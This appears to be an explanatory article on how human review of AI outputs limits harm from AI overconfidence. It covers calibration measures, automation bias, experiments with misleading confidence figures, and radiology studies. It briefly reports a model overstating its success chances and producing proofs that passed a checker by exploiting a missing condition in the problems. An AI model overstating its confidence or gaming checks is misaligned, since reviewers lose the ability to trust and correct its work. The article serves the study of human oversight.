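# How human review of AI outputs limits the harm from misplaced confidence

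## What it means for an AI to be overconfident, and what a reviewer adds

In human review of AI, a person checks an AI system's output before anyone acts on it. Hospitals, law firms, police forces and software companies use it because AI systems make mistakes, and a wrong output often looks like a right one. How much harm the check prevents depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of its errors the reviewer catches. The confidence an output conveys can lead the reviewer to misjudge both.

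In August 2026, researchers at Princeton and Rutgers had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, a language model from OpenAI, list 100 problems in geometric analysis that it rated itself at least 50% likely to solve. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) report in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* that the model had wrongly listed five problems as open when other mathematicians had already solved them. An audit found the mistake, and the researchers left all five out of their analysis. Without the audit, someone might have spent weeks on a problem that had already been solved.

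### Calibration and how to measure it

A system is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so about 90% of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that calibration is a property of a whole set of answers and is separate from accuracy. A model that gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence figures don't help identify the wrong 30%.

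Overconfidence is stated or implied confidence higher than actual accuracy. The simplest measure is a subtraction, mean confidence minus the share of answers that are right, but this can hide errors that cancel out. A model that is far too sure on hard questions and far too unsure on easy ones may come out near zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) deals with this by sorting answers into bins by confidence and averaging the gaps, ignoring their direction:

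ECE = sum over all bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − mean confidence in bin|

In the mathematics experiment, for example, the model stated its chance of success before attempting each problem. The researchers then excluded problems that already had solutions or turned out to have defective wording, which left 87.

| Stated chance | Problems | Mean stated chance | Solved | Share solved | Contribution to ECE |
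|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% | 0.230 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% | 0.124 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% | 0.107 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% | 0.041 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% | 0.010 |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% | 0.513 (before rounding) |

An expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.513 means that the model's stated chance of success was off by about 51 percentage points on average. The model should have solved around 54 of the problems by its own figures, but it solved nine. The forecasts covered only research problems that the model had picked for itself, and those below 50% were left out, so the ECE doesn't apply to everyday questions.

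The confidence scores were better at ranking the problems than at predicting how many the model would solve. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a stated chance of success of 75% or more (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%). So a confidence score can give a badly wrong estimate of how many errors to expect and still be of some use to a reviewer deciding which outputs to read first.

ECE depends on the choice of bins, and a model can push it towards zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Many researchers therefore prefer the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The model in the mathematics experiment scored 0.351, which is worse than always saying 50%.

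### Numbers, hedges and plain fluent prose

A language model computes a probability for each piece of text it generates, but the reader normally sees only the text. An explicit number, such as "80% sure", is the easiest sign of confidence to score. Models seldom give one unless asked, and the number can depend on how the request is phrased.

Verbal markers of confidence, such as "I think" or "it's definitely", are vague. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) prompted three 2024 models to include such markers in their answers to exam questions in five languages (*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*). About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o worded with near-absolute certainty were wrong, with rates ranging from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. The larger of two Llama models got 39% of its emphatic answers wrong, and they were no more accurate than its hedged ones.

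Readers also add noise when they interpret an AI's hedges. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found in its annotation work that people differ substantially in how much doubt they hear in the same hedge.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* averages over readers to get a usable score, which hides how much those readers differ. The language of a hedge also matters. When Rathi and colleagues had bilingual volunteers choose between relying on an AI's answer and looking it up, the same people were more willing to ignore a hedge in Japanese than its English translation.

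Most AI text carries no marker of confidence or doubt. Models tend to favour decisiveness over hedging, according to research by Ulmer and colleagues, which is reviewed in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026). Rathi and colleagues, drawing on earlier experiments, report that people rely on plain, unmarked answers even more than on emphatic ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to judge from a model's explanation alone how likely its answer was to be right. The volunteers guessed too high, and longer explanations raised their estimates even when the extra length did not improve accuracy. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal probabilities, the volunteers' estimates became more accurate. The models were older, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, but the finding concerns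 how people read, which probably changes more slowly than the models do.

### How well calibrated current models are

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of 11 models from 2025 and earlier. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, and their accuracy averaged 79%. This nine-point gap combines overconfidence on difficult question sets, such as logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam, with underconfidence on easy ones. Human judgment shows the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect.

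To isolate the effect of difficulty, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age already reached, and estimate the chance that the guess was within a certain number of years. Actuarial tables supply the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models gave a 34% chance when the true chance was just under 10%. For a margin of 20 years, they gave 80.5% when the true chance was 92%. The models' confidence rose as the task got easier, but by too little. This is a problem for reviewers because the confidence figures are most inflated on the tasks where errors are most common.

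*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixed set of 200 multiple-choice questions. The best models did well. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103, about the same as the 0.105 of a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, was among Google's most recent releases in the test, so newer models are not necessarily better calibrated. The human baseline comes from only one volunteer, and the question set is small.

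Models still show large gaps between confidence and accuracy on harder material. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* consists of 2,500 expert-level questions, which contributors had to make too hard for the frontier models of the time. When it was first published, models answered fewer than 10% correctly, with calibration errors above 80 points. On the September 2026 leaderboard, the top entry answers 55% correctly with a calibration error of 39, and the rest of the top ten have errors from 20 to 57. (The benchmark uses a root-mean-square average, which weights big gaps more heavily, so these numbers are not comparable with an ECE.) Calibration has improved a good deal, but even leading models' stated confidence is still far from reliable on difficult questions.

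Training is part of the cause. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice questions after their initial training, but that later stages, which tune them to follow instructions and please human raters, make calibration worse even as accuracy rises. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so models can score higher by guessing. Buyers cannot easily check a model's calibration either. The two researchers found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, though they describe this as an illustration and not a full survey.

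### Automation bias and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated output over other evidence, including one's own judgment. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on a wrong output, as when a clerk rejects a valid insurance claim because the software marked it as fraudulent. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it, as when the clerk approves a fraudulent claim because it was unmarked.

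The distinction comes from research on aircraft cockpits. In 1999 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people performing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was highly but not perfectly reliable. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to report, and followed its wrong advice even when other instruments contradicted it. Parasuraman and Manzey, reviewing the field in 2010, linked automation bias to complacency, which is paying less attention when a machine seems to be working well. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) cites them for the view that both arise from the same mechanisms of attention and decision-making.

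The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) concludes that automation bias, seen earlier in cockpits, persists with new AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI-suggested annotations. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort or when they had a favourable attitude to AI.

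Earlier reviews that Romeo and Conti summarise found that undue trust in AI grows as its outputs get harder to verify. They also found that an accurate system can make the problem worse, because users who rarely see a failure stop looking for one. In their own review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations from the AI often fail to improve decisions, but that getting people to put more effort into verification reduces complacency.

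Researchers call accepting wrong AI outputs over-reliance, rejecting right ones under-reliance, and accepting the right ones while rejecting the wrong ones appropriate reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, treat reliance as behaviour, distinct from trust. A person can distrust a system and still accept its output to save time. Counting acceptances is a poor measure of reliance because the person might have reached the same answer alone. Some experimenters therefore record people's initial answers, show them the AI's answers, and count how often they switch.

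### The arithmetic of review

The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and corrects before they take effect. With it, one can write down what review achieves:

harm that gets through = outputs × error rate × (1 − detection rate) × harm per error + harm from right outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes

Suppose a system produces 1,000 drafts with a stated reliability of 95%, but only 80% are right. The reviewer expects 50 errors, but there are 200. The detection rates below are invented for illustration.

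| Situation | Errors | Detection rate | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated figure true, careful reviewer | 50 | 90% | 5 |
| Stated figure false, careful reviewer | 200 | 90% | 20 |
| Stated figure false, reassured reviewer | 200 | 30% | 140 |

Miscalibration increases the harm in two ways here. The hidden errors multiply it by four, from 5 to 20. The false reassurance then multiplies it by seven, because a reviewer who believes that 19 drafts in 20 are fine reads them less closely. Together, the two effects multiply the harm by 28. How far scrutiny falls in practice is an empirical question, which researchers study by showing people a wrong confidence figure.

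Worse, the reassured reviewer gets no warning that the stated figure is wrong. Catching 30% of 200 errors means making 60 corrections, close to the 50 expected from that figure, so the system appears to be 95% reliable and the checking appears thorough. The careful reviewer makes 180 corrections and finds out within a day or so that the figure is false. To know its detection rate, an organisation has to learn the true number of errors some other way, for instance by having a second person recheck a sample or by planting known errors among the drafts. Bengio and colleagues mention a related proposal, "reliance drills", in which organisations periodically test their staff for over-reliance.

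The formula's last term, the errors a reviewer adds, is easy to forget. If the careful reviewer spoils 5% of the 800 right drafts, that adds 40 errors, twice as many as the reviewer missed. This term matters more as systems improve. With 990 right drafts and 10 wrong ones, a reviewer who catches nine errors and spoils 1% of the right drafts leaves slightly more errors than there were before the review. Whether the review then does more harm than good depends on how harmful each error is. The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, but a reviewer may catch a hundred typing mistakes and miss the one wrong dose.

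### What separates a draft from a decision

A reviewer can prevent an AI's error from causing any harm only if they can intervene before the output takes effect. A draft allows this because it has no effect until a person has checked and adopted it. If a bank's software blocks a card and an employee reviews the case the next morning, the software has already made the decision. The employee can reverse the block but can't undo the harm it caused overnight, however reliably they detect errors.

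An AI output that needs a person's signature may still be the final decision in practice if the signer lacks the time, evidence or authority to change it. For example, a reviewer who must clear 1,000 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than 29 seconds for each. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that even skilled professionals over-rely on plausible outputs when they lack the time or resources to evaluate them.

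Evidence here means independent information about the case, which the AI output did not supply, select or shape. Rereading a fluent draft provides none. In the mathematics experiment, the researchers had software check the model's proofs line by line, and two proofs passed although they did not settle the intended problems. The versions of the problems given to the model were missing a condition, and its answers exploited the omission. The software could not detect this because it tests only whether a proof establishes the statement it is given. Detecting it required a specific piece of evidence, the original problems. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both results from their count of successes.

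A reviewer has authority if they can overrule the output and have the change stand, without a penalty that makes agreeing the only sensible choice. An organisation that presents its AI system as authoritative weakens the reviewer's authority, even if no formal rule changes, because staff come to see oversight as unnecessary or unwelcome.

Without these conditions, a sign-off tends to become nominal review, which exists on paper but almost never changes the outcome. Laws that require a human decision-maker also have to distinguish nominal review from real review. A perfect reviewer of a system that is right 99% of the time would change only one output in a hundred, so a low rate of changes does not prove that a review is nominal. Judging the review requires comparing the changes with the errors the reviewer could have found.

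## Experiments that show people a wrong confidence figure

Researchers can test whether people check an AI's answers less carefully when it overstates its confidence. To do this, they keep the AI's accuracy fixed, vary the confidence shown, and count the wrong answers people accept. Most participants are online volunteers doing puzzles and quizzes for small bonuses, so the results are better evidence of how people read a confidence figure than of how professionals review cases.

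### An AI that claims ten points too much

In two experiments first posted online in 2024 and published in 2026, researchers asked 252 people to identify photos as New York, Chicago or San Francisco. On their own, people got about 65% of these photos right. Each participant answered alone, then saw an AI's answer and its confidence as a percentage, and gave a final answer. The AI was a script that got 70% of the photos right for every participant.

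The first experiment split 126 participants into three groups. One group's AI had an average confidence of 70%, which matched its accuracy. The other two groups saw averages of 80% and 60%, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below. Participants practised on ten photos and then judged 30 more, and nobody told them which answers were right.

Participants with the overconfident AI switched to its answer on 41% of the photos it got wrong, compared with 28% for those with the calibrated AI. Seeing the AI's answers raised their accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 12 for the calibrated group. In a survey after the practice round, only about 26% recognised that their AI was overconfident. Participants with the underconfident AI ignored more of its right answers.

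So a false figure weakens scrutiny, but much less than in the invented example where a reviewer's detection rate fell from 90% to 30%. The exaggeration was also small compared with how much current models overstate their confidence on hard questions. A larger exaggeration might mislead people more, or people might notice it more easily.

### High confidence on the wrong answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. As with the photos, participants answered alone before they saw the AI's suggestion. The simulated AI was right on half the puzzles and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. On eight puzzles the label was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. On seven it was the reverse, and on the other five it was medium.

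Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the confidence labels fit the AI's answers and by 2 points where the labels were misleading. Misleading labels led participants both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. When participants had the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one with high confidence, about one in three gave up the right answer. When the AI labelled the wrong answer as low confidence, about one in eight did. When participants had a wrong answer and the AI suggested the right one with low confidence, about six in seven kept their wrong answer.

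These numbers probably overstate what good calibration can achieve. The labels on the eight "calibrated" puzzles separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly, which even a well-calibrated confidence figure normally can't do. The two conditions also used different puzzles, in the same order for everyone, so part of the gap may come from the puzzles.

The participants also rated how useful the advice was, on a scale from 1 to 4. High-confidence advice averaged 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87. The gap was smaller between advice with fitting labels, which averaged 2.21, and advice with misleading ones, which averaged 2.09. A developer who goes by user ratings would have more reason to raise an AI's confidence than to correct it.

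Steyvers and colleagues found that volunteers overestimated a language model's accuracy when judging from its prose alone. They also measured a discrimination gap, which is how much worse people are than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Matching the wording to the model's confidence reduced both the overestimate and the discrimination gap. The discrimination gap matters more for review, because reviewers can correct an overestimate by trusting every answer less, but this does not help them decide which answers to doubt.

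### Telling people that the AI is overconfident

The second city-photo experiment tested that kind of general warning. Another 126 people did the same task, but before the practice round the researchers told them whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and explained the term with an example. Participants also learned after each practice photo whether their answer was right, and at the end of practice how accurate the AI had been. They got no feedback on the 30 photos in the main task.

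| | Overconfident AI, no warning | Overconfident AI, with warning and feedback | Calibrated AI, with the same information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was wrong | 41% | 32% | 29% |
| Did not switch to the AI's answer when it was right | 73% | 80% | 73% |
| Gain in accuracy | 7 points | 8 points | 12.5 points |

Most participants now recognised the overconfidence, and they followed less of the wrong advice. They also followed less of the right advice, and their accuracy gain was statistically no different from that of the people without a warning. (The percentages in the middle row seem to include photos on which the participant already agreed with the AI and had nothing to switch. If they didn't, there would be too few corrections to produce the gains in accuracy.)

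The warning concerned only the AI's confidence, but participants also lost trust in its answers, which were as accurate as before. The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photos, so general distrust could lead participants to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. The researchers still favour warning people, arguing that nobody can adjust for a fault they don't know about. But people who are warned that a system is overconfident still need a confidence score that helps them find its errors.

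### Learning from feedback

People can learn to correct for overconfidence if they find out each time whether the AI was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that claim. Each participant judged 50 times whether the AI was right, with immediate feedback each time. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could judge only by the confidence figure.

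The AI was right half the time. Participants with an overconfident AI judged correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% of the time in the last ten. The share of wrong AI answers they accepted fell from 62% to 19%.

Li and Steyvers model this learning with a short formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

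Here b is the person's baseline trust in the AI, and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. Once the person sees the outcome, the error in their expectation is g − v, where g is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Then b changes by a learning rate times this error, and w changes by a learning rate times this error times log(c ÷ (1 − c)).

The participants' average starting values were b = 0.60 and w = 0.69, so they took a claim of 90% confidence as about 89% likely to be right. Suppose a person with these values learns that such a claim was wrong, and that both learning rates are 0.18, a value chosen here for illustration. Then b drops to 0.44 and w to 0.34, and the person takes the next claim of 90% as about 76% likely to be right, 13 points lower than before. If the person never learns the outcome, there is no g, and in this model their trust does not change.

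That helps explain why so few people noticed the overconfidence in the first city-photo experiment, where they had no feedback. Many reviewers at work also find out late or never whether the output they approved was right. An organisation that wants its reviewers to learn would have to show them outcomes.

The dot task was also unusually easy to learn, because accepting every answer above about 75% confidence and rejecting the rest would have given 97% accuracy. Real confidence scores rarely separate right answers from wrong ones so cleanly. Li and Steyvers tested a less intuitive pattern, reversing the scale so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong. Despite feedback every time, 44% of participants were still no more than 60% accurate over the last 20 rounds.

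### Disclaimers, highlights and hidden answers

Since feedback is often missing, designers have tried changing how the advice looks. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three such changes on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the law-school entrance exam, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They gave an answer, read advice from GPT-4o, and answered again.

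One group saw the plain advice. A second saw it with a standard disclaimer that asked them to verify it. A third saw it with the words to which the model had given a low probability highlighted in red. The fourth read reasoning without the final answer, so participants had to work out the AI's recommendation themselves.

The table shows how often people followed the advice on the LSAT questions when it differed from their own first answer. About half of the advice was wrong. The ratio is the first column divided by the second, so a ratio of 1 would mean that people followed bad advice as often as good advice.

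| Version of the advice | Followed it when it would have helped | Followed it when it would not have helped | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Hidden answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting and hidden answers protected people from bad advice, but they also seem to have discouraged some people from following good advice, and neither improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. In the jar task, none of the changes improved the ratio. Hiding the answer there made people use the AI less, whether its advice was unhelpful (the share who moved towards it fell from 85% to 57%) or helpful (from 91% to 67%).

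The disclaimer on the LSAT questions was the exception. It made reliance more appropriate (p = 0.04) and is easy to add. But Bo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance alone. Each participant also saw only four pieces of advice. Someone who reads the same disclaimer under every answer for a year will probably stop noticing it, a risk the researchers also mention.

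Participants' confidence was a poor guide to how well they had done. On the LSAT questions, it rose more after they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the AI than after they made the right one.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Another remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021 along with other "cognitive forcing functions", design features that make people stop and think before accepting the AI's answer. These features reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the AI's answer and an explanation, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best.

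Participants in the city-photo, logic-puzzle and LSAT experiments all decided on an answer before seeing the AI's and still followed plenty of wrong advice, so deciding first is clearly not enough to prevent over-reliance. None of these experiments included a group that saw the AI's answer straight away, so they cannot show how much worse the results would have been. Bo and colleagues required a first answer partly because paid online participants may otherwise hardly engage with the task, which would make over-reliance look worse than it is.

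Reviewers who give their own answer first can compare it with the AI's. When the two differ, they have to judge which is more likely to be right, which requires a realistic view of their own ability. Ma and colleagues therefore tried to calibrate people's self-confidence instead of the AI's. They reported in 2024 that this improved joint performance and made reliance on the AI more rational in some respects.

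Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moves towards the AI's stated confidence. A reviewer who works with an overconfident system may therefore become too sure of their own judgment. It seems sensible to record the reviewer's first answer, and how sure they are of it, before they see the AI's figure.

### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

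If a confident AI makes people less careful, an organisation could stop asking them to review cases where the AI is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) works out when this is the better policy.

The starting point is V(x), the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after a calibrated AI has put the chance of "true" at x. Someone who just followed the AI would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger, so at x = 0.95 they would be right 95% of the time. A perfectly rational reviewer would do at least this well, because they would depart from the AI only when they had good enough evidence. If V(0.95) is only 0.90 for real people, their involvement adds five errors per hundred such cases.

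To measure V, the three economists had people judge whether factual statements were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability, had a link to a Google search, and learned the right answer after each statement. When the AI was confident, people did significantly worse than they would have by following it. They also put in less effort, measured by how long they took and whether they looked anything up, but this had little effect on accuracy. They lost more accuracy by trusting their own impressions too much and overruling an AI that was usually right.

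This is the opposite of what happened with the logic puzzles and the LSAT questions, where half of the advice was wrong, so people who followed it freely made many mistakes. The fact-checking AI was calibrated, and when it was confident there was seldom a good reason to disagree. The findings are compatible because the same habits of reading advice can lead people to rely too much on one system and too little on another.

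It also explains an awkward result that Fregosi and colleagues discuss. In 2022, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou found that overstating an AI's confidence could sometimes improve people's decisions. If people give good advice too little weight, exaggeration may push them closer to the right amount, but it increases the harm when the advice is bad.

In the fact-checking experiment, the best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's probability. Agarwal and colleagues used their estimate of V to predict the accuracy of five policies, then tested them in a second experiment. Every prediction was within 1.6 percentage points of the result. Withholding the AI's probability on the uncertain cases made no detectable difference. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the cases between people and the AI, and very little from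 having both work on the same case. When people had to make every decision, showing them the AI's probability helped significantly, and a simplified version with only three levels did about as well.

The scheme depends on calibration. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system marks 700 of its 1,000 outputs as 95% sure, that the organisation releases those 700 unread, and that a human reviewer would have got 90% of them right.

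| | Errors if the AI is right 95% of the time | Errors if it is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 700 outputs released unread | 35 | 105 |
| The same 700 with human review | 70 | 70 |

With a true figure of 95%, automation halves the number of errors. If the real accuracy is 85%, it adds 35 errors that a reviewer would have prevented. The organisation sees the same 95% on its screen in both cases. (The reviewer's accuracy would in practice also depend on how good the AI is, but the table holds it fixed for simplicity.)

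Agarwal and colleagues consider calibration a fairly weak requirement. A designer who has past AI assessments and the true answers can work out how often assessments stated at 95% were right, correct the figure, and repeat this as the cases slowly change. That is reasonable for fact-checking with a database of known answers. Correcting the figure is harder where the truth comes out late or only through human review, because an organisation that releases its confident outputs unread stops learning how many of them are wrong. It could keep carefully checking a random sample. In a sample of 100 of the 700 outputs, it should find about five errors if the 95% is true and about 15 if the real accuracy is 85%.

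A sudden change, such as a new model version or a new type of case, can make the correction outdated before the problem shows up in the sample. Averages can also hide a group of cases on which the AI is confidently wrong. An organisation might reasonably have people read every output where one error could cause serious harm, even if this lowers overall accuracy somewhat.

### When a person with AI does worse than one of them alone

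The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues raise the possibility that adding a person to a good AI system makes the results worse. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone examined this in a 2024 meta-analysis, *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the human–AI pairs did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

On the LSAT questions, participants were right 36% of the time on their own, and the AI's advice was right half the time. With the advice they reached 46%, better than they had done alone but worse than if they had always copied the AI. Bo and colleagues calculate that participants would have reached 62% if they had picked the right answer whenever either they or the AI had it.

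The average in the meta-analysis combines gains and losses. Pairs tended to beat both the person and the AI working alone when the person was the better of the two, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong about it. Losses were concentrated in tasks where people made a decision, such as a classification or a forecast, and pairs did better in tasks where they created something, such as a text.

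One exception is the city-photo experiment, where the AI was right 70% of the time and people about 65%. A gain of 12 points would put people with the calibrated AI at roughly 77%, above either alone. With the overconfident AI they would reach about 72%, so the false confidence figure would reduce their advantage over the AI alone from about 7 points to 2.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2023 or earlier, and AI systems have since become better at many of the tasks tested. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how their fact-checking results would change if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send people far fewer statements than before, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

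## Doctors given wrong AI readings and diagnoses

One might expect doctors to catch many more AI errors than volunteers judging city photos for a small bonus, who have little knowledge to check an AI's answer against. A radiologist, for example, can look at the same scan as the AI and has spent years learning to read scans. Several research groups have tested this by giving doctors wrong readings or diagnoses and measuring how often they still get the case right.

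### Mammograms with wrong ratings

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) on the BI-RADS scale, which grades how likely it is that an abnormality is cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that was presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Sánchez's review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), includes the experiment among its nine key studies.

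| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The last column is the detection rate. Experience roughly doubled it, but even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of the wrong ratings.

Copying every suggestion would have given 28 correct ratings out of 40. By the figures in the table, the inexperienced radiologists got about 25 and the very experienced ones between 28 and 29. The experts corrected five or six wrong suggestions and lost about five right ones, so their review barely changed the total. (Some of those losses may be ordinary disagreement, since radiologists often differ by one BI-RADS category.)

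The fall from 80% to 20% compares readings made with right advice to readings made with wrong advice. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we can't tell from this fall how much worse the radiologists did with wrong advice than they would have done alone. If, hypothetically, an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% correctly without help, then wrong advice lowered that by 40 points and right advice raised it by 20.

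The supposed AI never stated a confidence figure, but its ten correct suggestions at the start worked as a signal of confidence. Someone who knows nothing about a system's accuracy and sees it get ten out of ten right should expect about a 92% chance that its next answer is right, by a standard rule of probability (successes plus one, divided by trials plus two). Over the next 40 mammograms it was right 70% of the time. The radiologists therefore had a sensible reason to trust it too much. Hospital staff learn to trust software in much the same way, over weeks without visible mistakes. No group in the experiment saw an error early on, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the good start.

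Using a simulated system let the researchers control which suggestions were wrong, but it can't show how often a real product errs or on which images. Real errors may be harder to catch than invented ones if the software tends to fail on the same ambiguous images that puzzle radiologists, or easier if it makes crude mistakes that no person would. Also, no patient's treatment depended on the ratings. The detection rates in the table are good evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead expert readers, but a hospital shouldn't use them to predict its own rates.

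### Experience and false alarms

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists examined 20 scans of brain arteries for aneurysms, bulges in the artery wall that can burst. The study used real output from a commercial product, which had marked at least one aneurysm that was not there on ten of the scans and made only correct marks on the rest. The radiologists read every scan twice, once with the marks and once without, at least four weeks apart. As in the mammogram experiment, they first saw several correct examples (five here), which the researchers included partly to build trust.

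The table gives the share of false alarms that readers rated as certainly not an aneurysm. Each group had three readers, who made 30 such ratings in each condition.

| Readers | Without the AI's marks | With the AI's marks |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 63% | 63% |

The inexperienced readers also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for 21 of the 30 false alarms, up from nine. The change among moderately experienced readers was not statistically significant, and there was no change among the very experienced ones.

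Experience protected readers fully here but only partly with the mammograms. One likely reason is that the aneurysm software pointed to a specific place. A reader who doubts a mark can rotate the artery on the screen and see that the supposed bulge is a loop or the start of a small branch. A BI-RADS rating is more a matter of degree, so a radiologist who leans towards one category can easily be persuaded to choose the next one. The difference may also be due to chance, since three very experienced readers are too few to show that such readers are immune.

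The study also didn't test whether readers would overlook an aneurysm that the software missed, because all of the software's mistakes were false alarms. Many readers said they weren't worried about misses because they assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch everything. This belief could easily lead to omission errors.

The inexperienced readers found 69% of the aneurysms without the software and all of them with it. Their specificity, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, fell from 81% to 66%, though with so few cases the drop could be due to chance. All three groups read faster with the software, and the average time per scan fell by about a quarter.

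Radiologists who recognise a false alarm may also not feel free to dismiss it, so the patient can still get an unnecessary scan. Two of the radiologists said the legal risk would make them feel compelled to order a follow-up for an AI finding even when they doubted it. Another said that referring doctors become uneasy when they hear of an AI finding, so the radiologist has to justify disagreeing with it.

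Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's marks before the original images, which may have strengthened the marks' effect. Columbia University researchers who compared different orders found that clinicians were more likely to defer to an AI's suggestion if they saw it before forming their own judgment, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. This effect was particularly strong when physicians read a language model's explanation first.

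Working with AI may erode the skill that helps experienced doctors catch its errors. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations done without AI, doctors found an adenoma 28.4% of the time before AI assistance became routine and 22.4% of the time afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the clinics or patients could explain the drop. If AI did cause it, hospitals that rely on experienced staff to catch the software's errors can't assume those staff will stay as good at it.

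### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

Experience takes decades to build, so hospitals might prefer to train doctors in how AI fails. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a randomised trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

Forty-four physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group were given unaltered recommendations. The researchers planted errors in three of the other group's six recommendations, and meant these errors to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. Other doctors, who didn't know which group an answer came from, then scored the physicians' reasoning on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

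*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* found that the group with flawed recommendations scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. Flawed advice also lowered the score for the physicians' first-choice diagnosis, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

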